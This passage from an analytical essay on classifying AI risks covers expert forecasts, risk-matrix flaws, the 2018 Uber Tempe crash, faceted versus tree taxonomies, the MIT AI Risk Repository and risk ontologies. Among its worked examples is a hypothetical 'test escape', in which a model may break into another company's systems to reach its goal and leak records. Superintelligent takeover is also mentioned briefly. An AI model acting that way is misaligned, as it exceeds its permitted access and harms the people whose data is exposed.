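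Harm could reach the $100 billion threshold without a disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Americans told the FBI of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the median expert in the institute's survey expects losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Losses from 2026 to 2030 would then total well over $100 billion, though AI would account for only part of them. One expert in the Delphi study thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, even with mitigations.

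Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from a system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that estimates kidney function from routine tests. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. Without the formula, the same patients might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, and some of them might die anyway. Two experts who agreed about every death could therefore give very different grades, depending on which harm they counted.

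Risk estimates depend heavily on the severity threshold. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median as 0.47%.

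The 16% is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, whose experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi definition included intangible harms, which would raise the figure. The study also reports averages instead of medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 92%, the median is 2% but the average is 11%, which would put the risk on the list of those above 10%. People who volunteer for AI risk surveys may also be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

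MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". This argument would hold even if the estimate for dangerous capabilities were five times too high. The true figure would then be about 4%, and no regulator would license a nuclear power station with a 4% chance of killing a million people in five years. The argument is weaker where the definition of catastrophe covers economic losses, because regulators might well tolerate a 4% chance of losing $100 billion spread across the world economy.

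### Deaths, dollars and democracy

The threshold is problematic because it puts unlike harms on one scale. Saeri and colleagues described each of their five levels for ten areas of harm. Level 3, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. They thought the scale might be uneven, and suggested that a permanent authoritarian regime could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

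If the death and dollar halves of the catastrophe threshold were equivalent, each death would equal $100,000. The same calculation gives $2 billion per death for the institute's panel question and $2.2 million for a threshold used for its AI forecasts (100,000 deaths or $220 billion). Nobody proposed these figures as prices, but a lower figure makes it easier for a purely financial risk to count as a catastrophe.

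The levels also differ in what they measure. For physical harm, levels 1 and 2 differ in how badly people are injured, while levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in how many die. An accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 900,000 are both at level 4. A financial loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. This gap appeared when the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe, partly because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Reversibility appears mainly in the column for environmental damage.

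There is no column for psychological harm. This may help explain why overreliance and unsafe use of AI, a category that includes chatbot dependence, ranked 20th by severity but 8th when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

### Why multiplying scores fails

Many organisations grade risks with a risk matrix, a table with probability along one side and severity along the other. They often number the levels on each side from 1 to 5 and multiply a risk's two numbers to get its score.

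| Level | Probability in a year | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100% | 10,000 |

A fault that is certain to harm one person is rated 5 for probability and 1 for severity, so it scores 5, and the expected number of victims is one. A fault with a 0.1% chance of harming 100 people is rated 2 for probability and 3 for severity, so it scores 6, but the expected number of victims is 0.1. A manager who dealt with the highest score first would start with the fault that has a tenth as many expected victims.

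Multiplying the levels can put risks in the wrong order because the levels work like exponents. Level *p* on the probability scale means 10ᵖ⁻⁵ and level *s* on the severity scale means 10ˢ⁻¹ people, so the expected number of victims is 10ᵖ⁺ˢ⁻⁶. Adding the levels therefore gives the right order. Five combinations (5 and 1, 4 and 2, 3 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 5) lead to one expected victim, but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5.

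Adding works here only because every step is exactly tenfold. The Delphi study's scale has uneven steps. Between levels 3 and 4, the upper limit for deaths rises about 10,000-fold, while the upper limit for financial loss rises 100-fold.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices in general and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. Many AI harms probably have this pattern. Companion chatbots, for instance, may often leave users a little lonelier and only rarely contribute to a death.

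Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. This is good advice for voice fraud, since banks know roughly how often it happens and what it costs. It is harder to follow for a risk that has never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that analysts may then have to rely on expert judgement, whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. Even so, an expert who says "between 0.1% and 2%" gives more information than one who says "level 2", because the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

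Some AI companies have used more elaborate scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that rates hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying frequency, the sum of duration and speed of onset, and the sum of detectability and predictability. The evaluation gave the company 0% for defining its method precisely, because the framework didn't explain how to arrive at the numbers. More fundamentally, the formula is meant to represent likelihood times severity times observability, but it measures severity only by duration and speed of onset. It leaves out how many people the hazard harms and how badly.

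### Ranking the eight cases twice

To rank the eight cases by expected harm, we need amounts instead of levels. Suppose an inconvenience counts as 1 point, a serious setback as 10, and the gravest harms, such as death, as 100. Multiplying these points by the number of victims and the probability gives the expected harm for a year. The figures are invented, though the numbers of victims for hiring bias, chatbot dependence and poisoned data follow earlier examples. The last column ranks irreversible cases first, then partly reversible ones, and orders each group by expected harm.

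| Case | Chance × people × points each | Expected points | Can anyone undo it? | Rank by expected harm | Rank with irreversibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 50% × 100,000 × 10 | 500,000 | Partly | 1 | 4 |
| Trading crash | 5% × 1,000,000 × 1 | 50,000 | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| Water use | 50% × 40,000 × 1 | 20,000 | No, if a wetland dies | 3 | 1 |
| Chatbot dependence | 100% × 100 × 100 | 10,000 | No, if users die | 4 | 2 |
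| Hiring bias | 100% × 720 × 10 | 7,200 | Partly | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned data | 50% × 200 × 10 | 1,000 | Yes | 6 | 7 |
| Test escape | 10% × 1,000 × 1 | 100 | No, once records leak | 7 | 3 |
| Voice fraud | 10% × 1 × 10 | 1 | Yes | 8 | 8 |

The trading crash falls from second place to sixth because an exchange can cancel trades and prices can recover. Water use rises to first because its harm to the wetland is considered irreversible. Its points cover only the inconvenience to residents, so the harm to the wetland adds nothing to its expected harm.

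The best argument for putting irreversibility first is that the risk estimates may be wrong. If a trading crash turns out to be ten times more likely than expected, regulators can change the rules after the first one, but if they underestimate the risk to the wetland by as much, they will probably find out too late to save it. Regulators with poor information therefore have a reason to act earlier on harms that nobody can undo.

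Taken literally, though, the rule ignores size. It puts the test escape, which would expose 1,000 people's records, above job loss, which has 5,000 times as many expected points. A regulator could avoid this by giving priority only to irreversible harms above a minimum size, say 5,000 points. Water use and chatbot dependence would still come first, but the test escape would drop back to seventh.

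The rankings also depend on rating job loss as "partly" reversible. Someone who leaves school and can't find a first job may earn less for life, and a coder who considered that irreversible would put job loss first in both rankings. Voice fraud comes last in both because the entry covers a single crime. If it covered 100,000 attempts across a country, each with the same chance of success, it would have 100,000 expected points and come second by expected harm.

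## Cases with several causes and several harms

A severity grade leaves out why a harm happened, and serious accidents usually have several causes. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Writers have cited her death as an example of human error and also of commercial pressure. Evidence supports both readings, and the official investigators found more causes.

### The last six seconds

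The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones, and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded.

The car was driving itself at 44 mph, at night, when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane, though she was walking into the car's path.

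The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. After that second, hard braking could no longer do so, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

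Volvo had built the car with an emergency brake, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. The brake avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the decision to disable the brake to commercial pressure, whereas Uber told the investigators that the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and that the car had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. These explanations are compatible, because Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later and could perhaps have solved them before the crash if it had been willing to wait.

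The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber filmed its operators, and although supervisors rarely watched the videos, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the year before the crash. Uber had no safety division, and Arizona did not review companies' plans before they tested cars on public roads with an operator inside.

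The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The software's failure to recognise her is among the investigators' 19 findings but is not in the statement of probable cause.

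### Four axes, four causes

| Axis | Code | Cause the code leads to | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Perception failure | Software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions | Keep the positions when the classification changes |
| Actor | Human | The operator watching television | Monitor operators' attention |
| Intent | Unintentional, perhaps reckless | Managers who knew that operators used phones and still relied on one per car | Restore the second operator |
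| Timing | Before deployment, during testing | Arizona's decision to allow road tests without review | Require approval before testing |

Each code is defensible, and a team that used only one axis would make only one of the four repairs. Other careful coders might fill in the table differently. The actor code follows the probable cause, but someone who started from the car's data could just as well choose "AI". The timing is awkward to code as "before deployment" because Uber had given members of the public free rides in its test cars until November 2017, four months before the crash.

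### Against the single root cause

In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in some systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Chin explains that small failures can then combine into a disaster, even if each component seems to work as intended.

The Tempe crash partly fits this theory. Uber delayed the car's braking by one second while relying on one operator to watch the road, and each choice made the other more dangerous. But the danger was easy to foresee. Uber's training included motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Calling the crash a normal accident could excuse a company that had plenty of warning.

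Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident happens when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if no part has broken. Investigators who take this approach look for inadequate control at every level, from the software and the operator to managers and regulators.

This approach can reveal dangers that a search for a faulty part would miss, such as a reliable machine making its operator less watchful. According to the NTSB, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. Making the software somewhat more reliable without changing the supervision might have made her more likely to look away.

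Uber changed both its software and its working practices. If it had accepted a single root cause, it could have replaced the operator and kept both the same. The new software brakes immediately, keeps track of people when their classification changes and accounts for jaywalkers. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and created a safety department.

A weakness of the systems approach is that it has no natural point at which to stop adding causes. A federal regulator, whose guidance on automated cars was voluntary, sat above Arizona, and Congress sat above the regulator. The road may also have played a part. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The investigators did not list this as a factor, and they could not establish how Herzberg had reached the reservation. Anyone who classifies such a crash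 needs a rule for which causes to include.

### Four coding rules

| Rule | What the Tempe record would contain | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause only | Operator inattention | The software, the company and the state |
| "Other" or "several" | "Other" | Which causes were involved |
| Multiple labels | Perception, braking, operator, company, state | The order of the causes and the links between them |
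| Chain of events | The timeline from detection to impact | Easy comparison with other cases, and conditions that are not events |

Recording only the main cause of each case produces totals that add up to 100%, which are easy to chart. But Landsberg notes that driver error typically figures in more than 90% of road crashes, and a database that recorded only that cause would give car makers and road builders little reason to change anything.

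Slattery and colleagues treat risks with several possible labels differently in their two taxonomies. If several answers fit on an axis such as entity or timing, their coders record "other". If several domains fit, the coders choose the most relevant one. The Tempe crash would probably be "other" for entity, the same label they give to a risk with no specified source. For domain, a coder would have to choose between lack of capability (the software), overreliance (the operator) and governance failure (Arizona). The "other" label reflects the difficulty of choosing, but a regulator can't do much with it. Separate labels for "several causes" and "cause unknown" would help, because an unknown cause calls for more investigation.

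Using several labels per case keeps more information than using one, but it gives extra weight to cases that were investigated thoroughly. Suppose a database has 100 accidents. Ten were fully investigated and have five causes each, while the other 90 have one cause each, taken from a news story. The ten accidents then supply 50 of the 140 labels, or 36%. If investigators mostly study car crashes, the causes of car crashes will seem more common than they are. Labels also leave out how the causes depended on one another, such as when the software's design relied on an operator who wasn't watching.

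The same problem arises when a case has several harms. Suppose the thief in the poisoned data case takes money from 200 customers and copies the private records of 150 of them. Recording only the main harm would hide the loss of privacy. Recording both gives 350 harms, which a reader could mistake for 350 victims.

Describing an incident as a chain of events preserves the order in which things happened. The NTSB's timeline shows that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg for more than four seconds before the braking delay began, so better braking rules alone would have left little time to act. But the investigation took 20 months, and few AI incidents will get that much attention. Chains also suit events better than lasting conditions. The investigators had to describe Arizona's lack of a review process separately because it did not fit on a timeline measured in seconds.

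For most databases, the best compromise is probably to give each case several labels and mark one as the main cause. The editors should publish their rule for choosing the main cause, and keep full causal chains for the most serious cases.

### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Chin's method describes a risk on seven dimensions and then maps a pathway from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. Here is the method applied to the trading crash.

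| Dimension | Question | Trading crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause the harm? | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by doing something well or by failing? | Competent: each agent trades as its firm intended |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | AI |
| Polarity | Is one agent involved, or several? | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Do the causes follow in a simple line, or do they feed back on one another? | Non-linear |
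| Reach | Does the harm stay with those taking part? | Externalised, because it reaches people with pensions |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a result of an earlier one? | First-order for the losses, second-order if firms then cut jobs |

The dimensions help identify broad measures. For multi-agent risks, for instance, Chin recommends mapping how the agents interact, and for non-linear risks, a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's work. The pathway helps identify measures for a particular scenario.

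Suppose ten firms each run an agent that sells when the price has fallen far enough. The first firm's agent sells at a fall of 1%, the second at 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. The hazard is this set of agents. The event is an ordinary sale that lowers the price by 1%. The first agent then sells, which takes the fall to 2% and makes the second agent sell, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 11%. The consequence is that pension savers lose money.

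If the 1% agent had waited for a fall of 2%, the price would have stopped falling after the first sale. Calling that agent the main cause would be odd, because its rule is only slightly more cautious than the next agent's. Regulators could reduce the hazard by testing the agents together, an exchange could halt trading during the event, and cancelling trades afterwards could limit the consequence.

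Some of Chin's codes are hard to follow. Chin defines reach as "internalised" when the harm stays mostly with those directly involved, but applies the label to chemical and biological attacks, whose victims usually had no part in making the weapon. For gradual loss of control over AI, the detailed analysis lists competency as "variable", while the summary lists it as "competent". Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. "Variable" also works much like "other": environmental and geopolitical risks are both coded this way on three of the seven dimensions.

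### Harms that build up

A pathway built around a single event describes a sudden catastrophe better than it describes a slow decline. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk consists of smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Chin uses the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for accumulative risk, since prices fell within minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years.

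The same pattern can occur on a smaller scale. Suppose a town's reservoir holds 500 days' supply, and a data centre uses 40 days' worth more than rain replaces each year. After ten years, 100 days' supply remains, and a dry summer that uses 120 days' worth empties the reservoir. In the first year, the same summer would have left 340 days' supply. A coder recording the event would probably list drought as the cause and omit AI.

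The town would learn more from measuring the reservoir every year and agreeing beforehand on a level at which the data centre must use less water. Agreeing early matters because almost any bad event has many earlier conditions that somebody could blame afterwards.

### How much did AI contribute?

The town's drought raises the question of how large a part AI must play before a harm counts as an AI harm. The insurer Allianz Commercial answers this question with four categories, according to the technology news site IT-Online.

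| Category | AI's part in the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI system is the primary cause | Hiring bias |
| Related | AI is a material factor, but the loss arises from wider business, legal or other problems | Investors sue a company that exaggerated what its AI could do |
| Accelerated | AI enables or speeds up malicious activity | Voice fraud |
| Dependency | Something else starts the problem, but reliance on AI makes it longer or more expensive | A flood stops an AI-run warehouse that has no manual backup |

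The dependency category is the most useful addition because classifying cases only by their main cause would miss these losses. Suppose the flooded warehouse would have lost £20,000 if its staff could have worked by hand, but loses £300,000 because nobody remembers how. Reliance on AI accounts for £280,000 of the loss, although the AI system made no error.

These are kinds of contribution, and they aren't ranked by size. The dependency loss at the warehouse could easily exceed a direct loss from one piece of bad advice. The line between direct and related losses is also open to dispute. In Tempe, the software was driving the car that hit Herzberg, which suggests a direct loss, but an insurer who followed the NTSB's probable cause would call it related.

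Allianz argues that confirmed claims understate AI's role in losses because insurers often record these losses under older headings such as cyber, crime or product liability. AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers in Allianz's current claims data, but it ranks second in the company's 2026 survey of business risks. Allianz sells cover against such risks, so it has a reason to expect large hidden losses. Its explanation is still plausible, because an AI voice fraud that a bank's insurer files under "crime" would not appear in a count of AI claims.

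## Choosing between a tree and independent labels

An insurer that files an AI voice fraud under "crime" could still count it as an AI claim if every claim also had a label for AI's part in the loss. If each claim can have only one heading, the insurer has to choose between crime and AI. Librarians have long had the same problem, because a book may cover several subjects but can stand on only one shelf.

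A hierarchical classification is a tree whose branches divide into smaller branches, with each item at the end of one branch. A faceted classification labels each item separately on several axes, which librarians call facets.

### Books and shelves

The Indian librarian and mathematician S. R. Ranganathan published the first major faceted scheme, the Colon Classification, in 1933. Librarians who use it build a label from parts, with punctuation between them, instead of looking up a subject in a finished list. A book about Indian research in 1950 on treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays gets the codes for medicine, lungs, tuberculosis, treatment, X-ray, research, India and 1950. Ranganathan had to list only the parts, so the scheme can describe subjects that nobody had thought of in 1933.

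Kwasnik (1999), in *The Role of Classification in Knowledge Representation and Discovery*, describes the steps for building such a scheme: choosing the facets, developing each one, analysing the items with them, and fixing a "citation order" for the parts of the label. The order matters in a library because books are shelved by their labels. If medicine comes first, a historian of India has to look for the tuberculosis book among the medical books, so shelving turns the facets back into a tree. A database avoids this because it can sort the same records by any label, as an online shop does when customers filter shoes by size or price.

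Facets also suit a subject that is still changing, since, as Kwasnik points out, their designers don't need complete knowledge of the material.

A tree is easier to read than a set of independent labels. It fits on a page and gives each item one place, so nobody counts an item twice. Its later questions can depend on earlier answers. In Critch and Russell's accountability tree, asking whether the creators intended harm makes sense only if there is one group of creators. Five independent yes-or-no labels would allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, many of them meaningless, whereas the tree has six types.

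A tree doesn't record answers to questions that a case never reaches. The case of the thief whose bank-robbing program shut down hospitals was filed under "bigger than expected", with no record that the thief was a criminal. Separate labels would have recorded that as well.

### Twelve labels or 81 branches

Suppose a taxonomy has four axes with three categories each. Treating the axes as independent facets takes 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 labels, while a tree that splits on each axis in turn needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 end branches. Adding axes or categories widens the gap.

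| Change to the scheme | Labels as facets | End branches as a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Four axes of three categories | 12 | 81 |
| Add a fourth category to one axis | 13 | 108 |
| Add a fifth axis of three categories instead | 15 | 243 |

Facets need fewer labels than a tree to describe the same 81 combinations, and readers can do more searches directly with them. On each of the original scheme's four axes, a reader can pick one of three categories or leave the axis open, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible searches. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 points at which a reader can stop, and each matches one search. For the other 135 searches, the reader has to gather items from several branches. If intent is the tree's last question, for example, the deliberate risks are at the ends of 27 branches.

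If every branch of a tree divides risks by the same criteria, a computer can quickly find all the risks that share a label, even when they sit in different branches. The tree is then a set of independent labels shown in a fixed order.

Missing information is harder to handle in a tree than with independent labels. A bank may know that customers have lost money months before it knows who took it. With independent labels, the bank can record the harm and leave the actor blank. In a tree that splits by actor first, the bank can't place the case unless there is a branch for unknown actors.

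### Two trees from the eight cases

The eight cases show what the order of questions does. With the actor first, the tree looks like this:

- Human
  - Money: voice fraud, poisoned data
  - Work: job loss
  - Environment: water use
- AI
  - Money: trading crash
  - Work: hiring bias
  - Confidential data: test escape
- Human and AI together
  - Mental health: chatbot dependence

With the harm first, it becomes:

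- Money
  - Human: voice fraud, poisoned data
  - AI: trading crash
- Work
  - Human: job loss
  - AI: hiring bias
- Environment
  - Human: water use
- Confidential data
  - AI: test escape
- Mental health
  - Human and AI together: chatbot dependence

Both trees end in the same seven groups, so the order affects only what a reader can find quickly. A regulator who wants to know which harms come from people's decisions can read one branch of the actor-first tree, but would have to read three branches of the harm-first tree to find the same four cases. A bank planning compensation would prefer the harm-first tree because it puts all three financial losses together, while the actor-first tree splits them between "human" and "AI".

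Neither tree helps the engineer who checks models before release and wants cases sorted by timing, because the three cases that start before deployment are in three different end groups whichever question comes first. With facets, the engineer could filter by timing and see all three together.

### How the MIT repository combines the two

The AI Risk Repository uses both a tree and independent labels. Slattery and colleagues began with 17,288 records from databases, reference lists and experts. Software used their early screening decisions to predict which other records were likely to be relevant, so the reviewers could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 from later recommendations, for a total of 74.

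The team classified the risks in these documents using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick the most suitable existing taxonomy, use it to code a sample, change it wherever items don't fit, and repeat until it covers everything relevant. This is quicker than building a taxonomy from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the chosen taxonomy acts as a "lens" on the material.

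An early version of the Causal Taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's table, had four categories for cause, five for intent and four for timing, for a total of 13 labels and 80 combinations. The coders found that most of the clearly described risks fitted one of two main categories on each axis, so the team reduced each axis to those two plus "other". The resulting version has three axes (entity, intent and timing), with nine labels and 27 combinations.

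The Domain Taxonomy started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. One researcher used it to classify 100 risks. Many of the risks that didn't fit involved unsafe or insecure systems, so the team added a seventh area. After two more rounds and later updates, the taxonomy had seven domains and 24 subdomains, shown here with shortened names.

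| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 13% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% |
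| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% |

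This part is a tree with two levels, and some risks were hard to place in it. The second draft gave lethal autonomous weapons a heading under AI system safety. The final version puts them mainly under malicious actors because people usually use them deliberately, although the team notes that they can also fail in ways nobody intended. AI welfare went under safety because "safety" could include protecting AI systems from people as well as people from AI systems. A coder using independent labels could have recorded both the weapon and the malfunction without stretching the meaning of a heading.

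The repository also reflects its starting point, since six of its seven domains are recognisably Weidinger's areas. It lacks headings for physical and financial harm, which it might have had if the team had started from a list of injuries and losses.

Each risk gets one of 24 subdomains and three causal labels, each chosen from three options, so the scheme needs 24 + 9 = 33 labels. A single tree would need 24 × 27 = 648 end branches, with an average of only two or three risks in each.

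### What the crossed labels reveal

Because the causal labels are separate, Slattery and colleagues could make a table showing the share of risks with each of the 27 combinations of labels.

| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | under 2% |
| Before deployment | AI | under 2% | 2% | under 2% |
| Before deployment | Other | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |
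| After deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| After deployment | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| After deployment | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other timing | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Other timing | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Other timing | Other | under 2% | 2% | 8% |

About a third of the risks fall into two combinations of labels. In 18% of the risks, people deliberately cause harm after deployment, and in 14%, AI systems cause harm unintentionally after deployment. If the three labels were unrelated, we would expect about 8% and 9%, based on how common each label is.

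Only about half the risks have a definite answer on all three axes, and the rest are labeled "other" on at least one. Those risks are still of some use in a faceted database, because a risk with unclear intent may have clear timing.

Nearly empty cells can also be informative. Kwasnik's *The Role of Classification Structures in Reflecting and Building Theory* uses the periodic table to show how classification and theory are connected. Mendeleev left gaps in his table and correctly predicted elements that would fill them. A grid of risks isn't based on a natural law as the periodic table is, so an empty cell may describe something that can't happen or something that few people have considered. The cell for harm that an AI system causes intentionally before deployment contains fewer than 30 of the 1,480 coded risks. The test escape belongs in that cell if the model broke into the other company's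 systems to reach its goal. On the same reading, the break-in at Hugging Face belongs there too.

### A domain that repeats an axis

The domain for malicious actors largely duplicates the intent axis, so the intent label adds little information about risks in that domain. The repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the domain by "intentional misuse", and coders labelled 82% to 89% of the risks in each of its three subdomains intentional.

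The overlap can also mislead someone who wants a list of deliberate harms, because the domain looks like that list but contains only about half of the risks that people cause intentionally. Those risks make up 23% of the total. The domain holds 16% of all risks, and people deliberately cause about three quarters of these, or roughly 12% of the total. Many of the intentional risks outside the domain are attacks on AI systems, which are classified under privacy and security. Filtering by entity and intent would find the risks both inside and outside the domain.

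Intent also separates similar harms. If a chatbot invents a false cure, the risk goes under misinformation. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to promote the same cure and sell pills, the risk goes under malicious actors, though the patients believe the same falsehood. A cleaner design would keep intent out of the domains and classify both as false information. The malicious actors domain does have a practical advantage, since a police force or a trust-and-safety team can find much of what it deals with there.

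Aggarwal and colleagues also keep causes separate from their tree of AI risks in India, which ends in 37 classes, such as caste bias and data leakage. They label the timing, entity and intent of each class separately for each sector, because these vary between sectors such as lending and education. Data leakage, for example, could come from a badly configured dashboard at a lender or from a thief at a school.

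The top of their tree is less settled than the bottom. They built it upwards from cases, and describe two top-level groups in one place and five in another. Their full list calls one group "Intentional/Others", although it includes environmental damage. Readers who start from the top would find this confusing, but a search for "caste bias" would work with any version of the top level.

### Storing the links between causes and harms

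Facets don't record how the labels are connected. Suppose a poisoned model and weak password rules both contribute to an incident in which attackers steal customers' money and private records. A faceted record can list two causes and two harms, but it can't show whether the poisoned model led to the theft of the money, the records, or both.

In computing, an ontology is a formal set of concepts and the relations that may hold between them, written so that a program can process it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* presents two that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 concepts and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies 402 narrower concepts, including 44 risk sources and 20 controls, which are measures against a risk.

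One of the paper's examples is Uber's system for checking drivers' identities by face recognition. If the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver could lose both the contract with Uber and the licences needed for the work. Reports of failures mostly involved drivers from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups. In AIRO's terms, an entry might look like this:

| Concept | Possible entry | Linked to |
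|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The software recognises some groups' faces less reliably | The risk |
| Risk | The system fails to recognise a genuine driver | The consequence |
| Consequence | Uber ends the driver's contract | The impact |
| Impact | The driver loses income, and minority drivers lose more often | The people affected |
| Control | A person checks each failed match before Uber acts | The risk |

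AIRO separates a consequence, which may concern only the company, from its impact on people, society or the environment. A company's own records might stop at "contract ended" because the company considered the matter closed. AIRO's links also let a program trace lost income back to every system and risk source that could cause it.

Links also help describe controls, because in AIRO a control can act on a source, a risk, a consequence or an impact. VioGén, a system used by Spanish police, estimates how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again. Its score depends on a questionnaire with ambiguous questions. Officers can raise the score, but according to an audit that the paper cites, they usually trusted it. A record with links would show that the officers' power to raise the score can address a wrong score but not the questions behind it. A single label reading "human oversight: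 yes" would leave this out.

AIRO's main concepts are separate from the lists beneath them because the law kept changing. The work went through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The main concepts barely changed, but the lists did, and removing them from AIRO made it easier to maintain. A designer of facets could likewise fix the axes early and leave the categories open to revision.

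The paper says the MIT repository, which comes as spreadsheets, is not machine-readable. This is a little harsh, since programs can read spreadsheets, but the repository's labels don't have fixed meanings. Number 4.2 stands for cyberattacks and weapons in the *Patterns* paper and for fraud on the website. A company that matched records from the two sources by number would confuse the two categories. AIRO and VAIR avoid this by giving each concept a permanent web address.

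The evidence that the ontologies work is limited so far. Their developers tested them on one invented case and two real ones. They also counted 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper, of which 22 reuse the ontology, including IBM's risk tools. This suggests that other people find it usable, but doesn't show that they classify risks more accurately with it. Someone also has to establish the links in an ontology, and a news story seldom contains enough evidence to do so. If they guess, the link looks the same in a database as a proven one.

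### When each structure is the better choice

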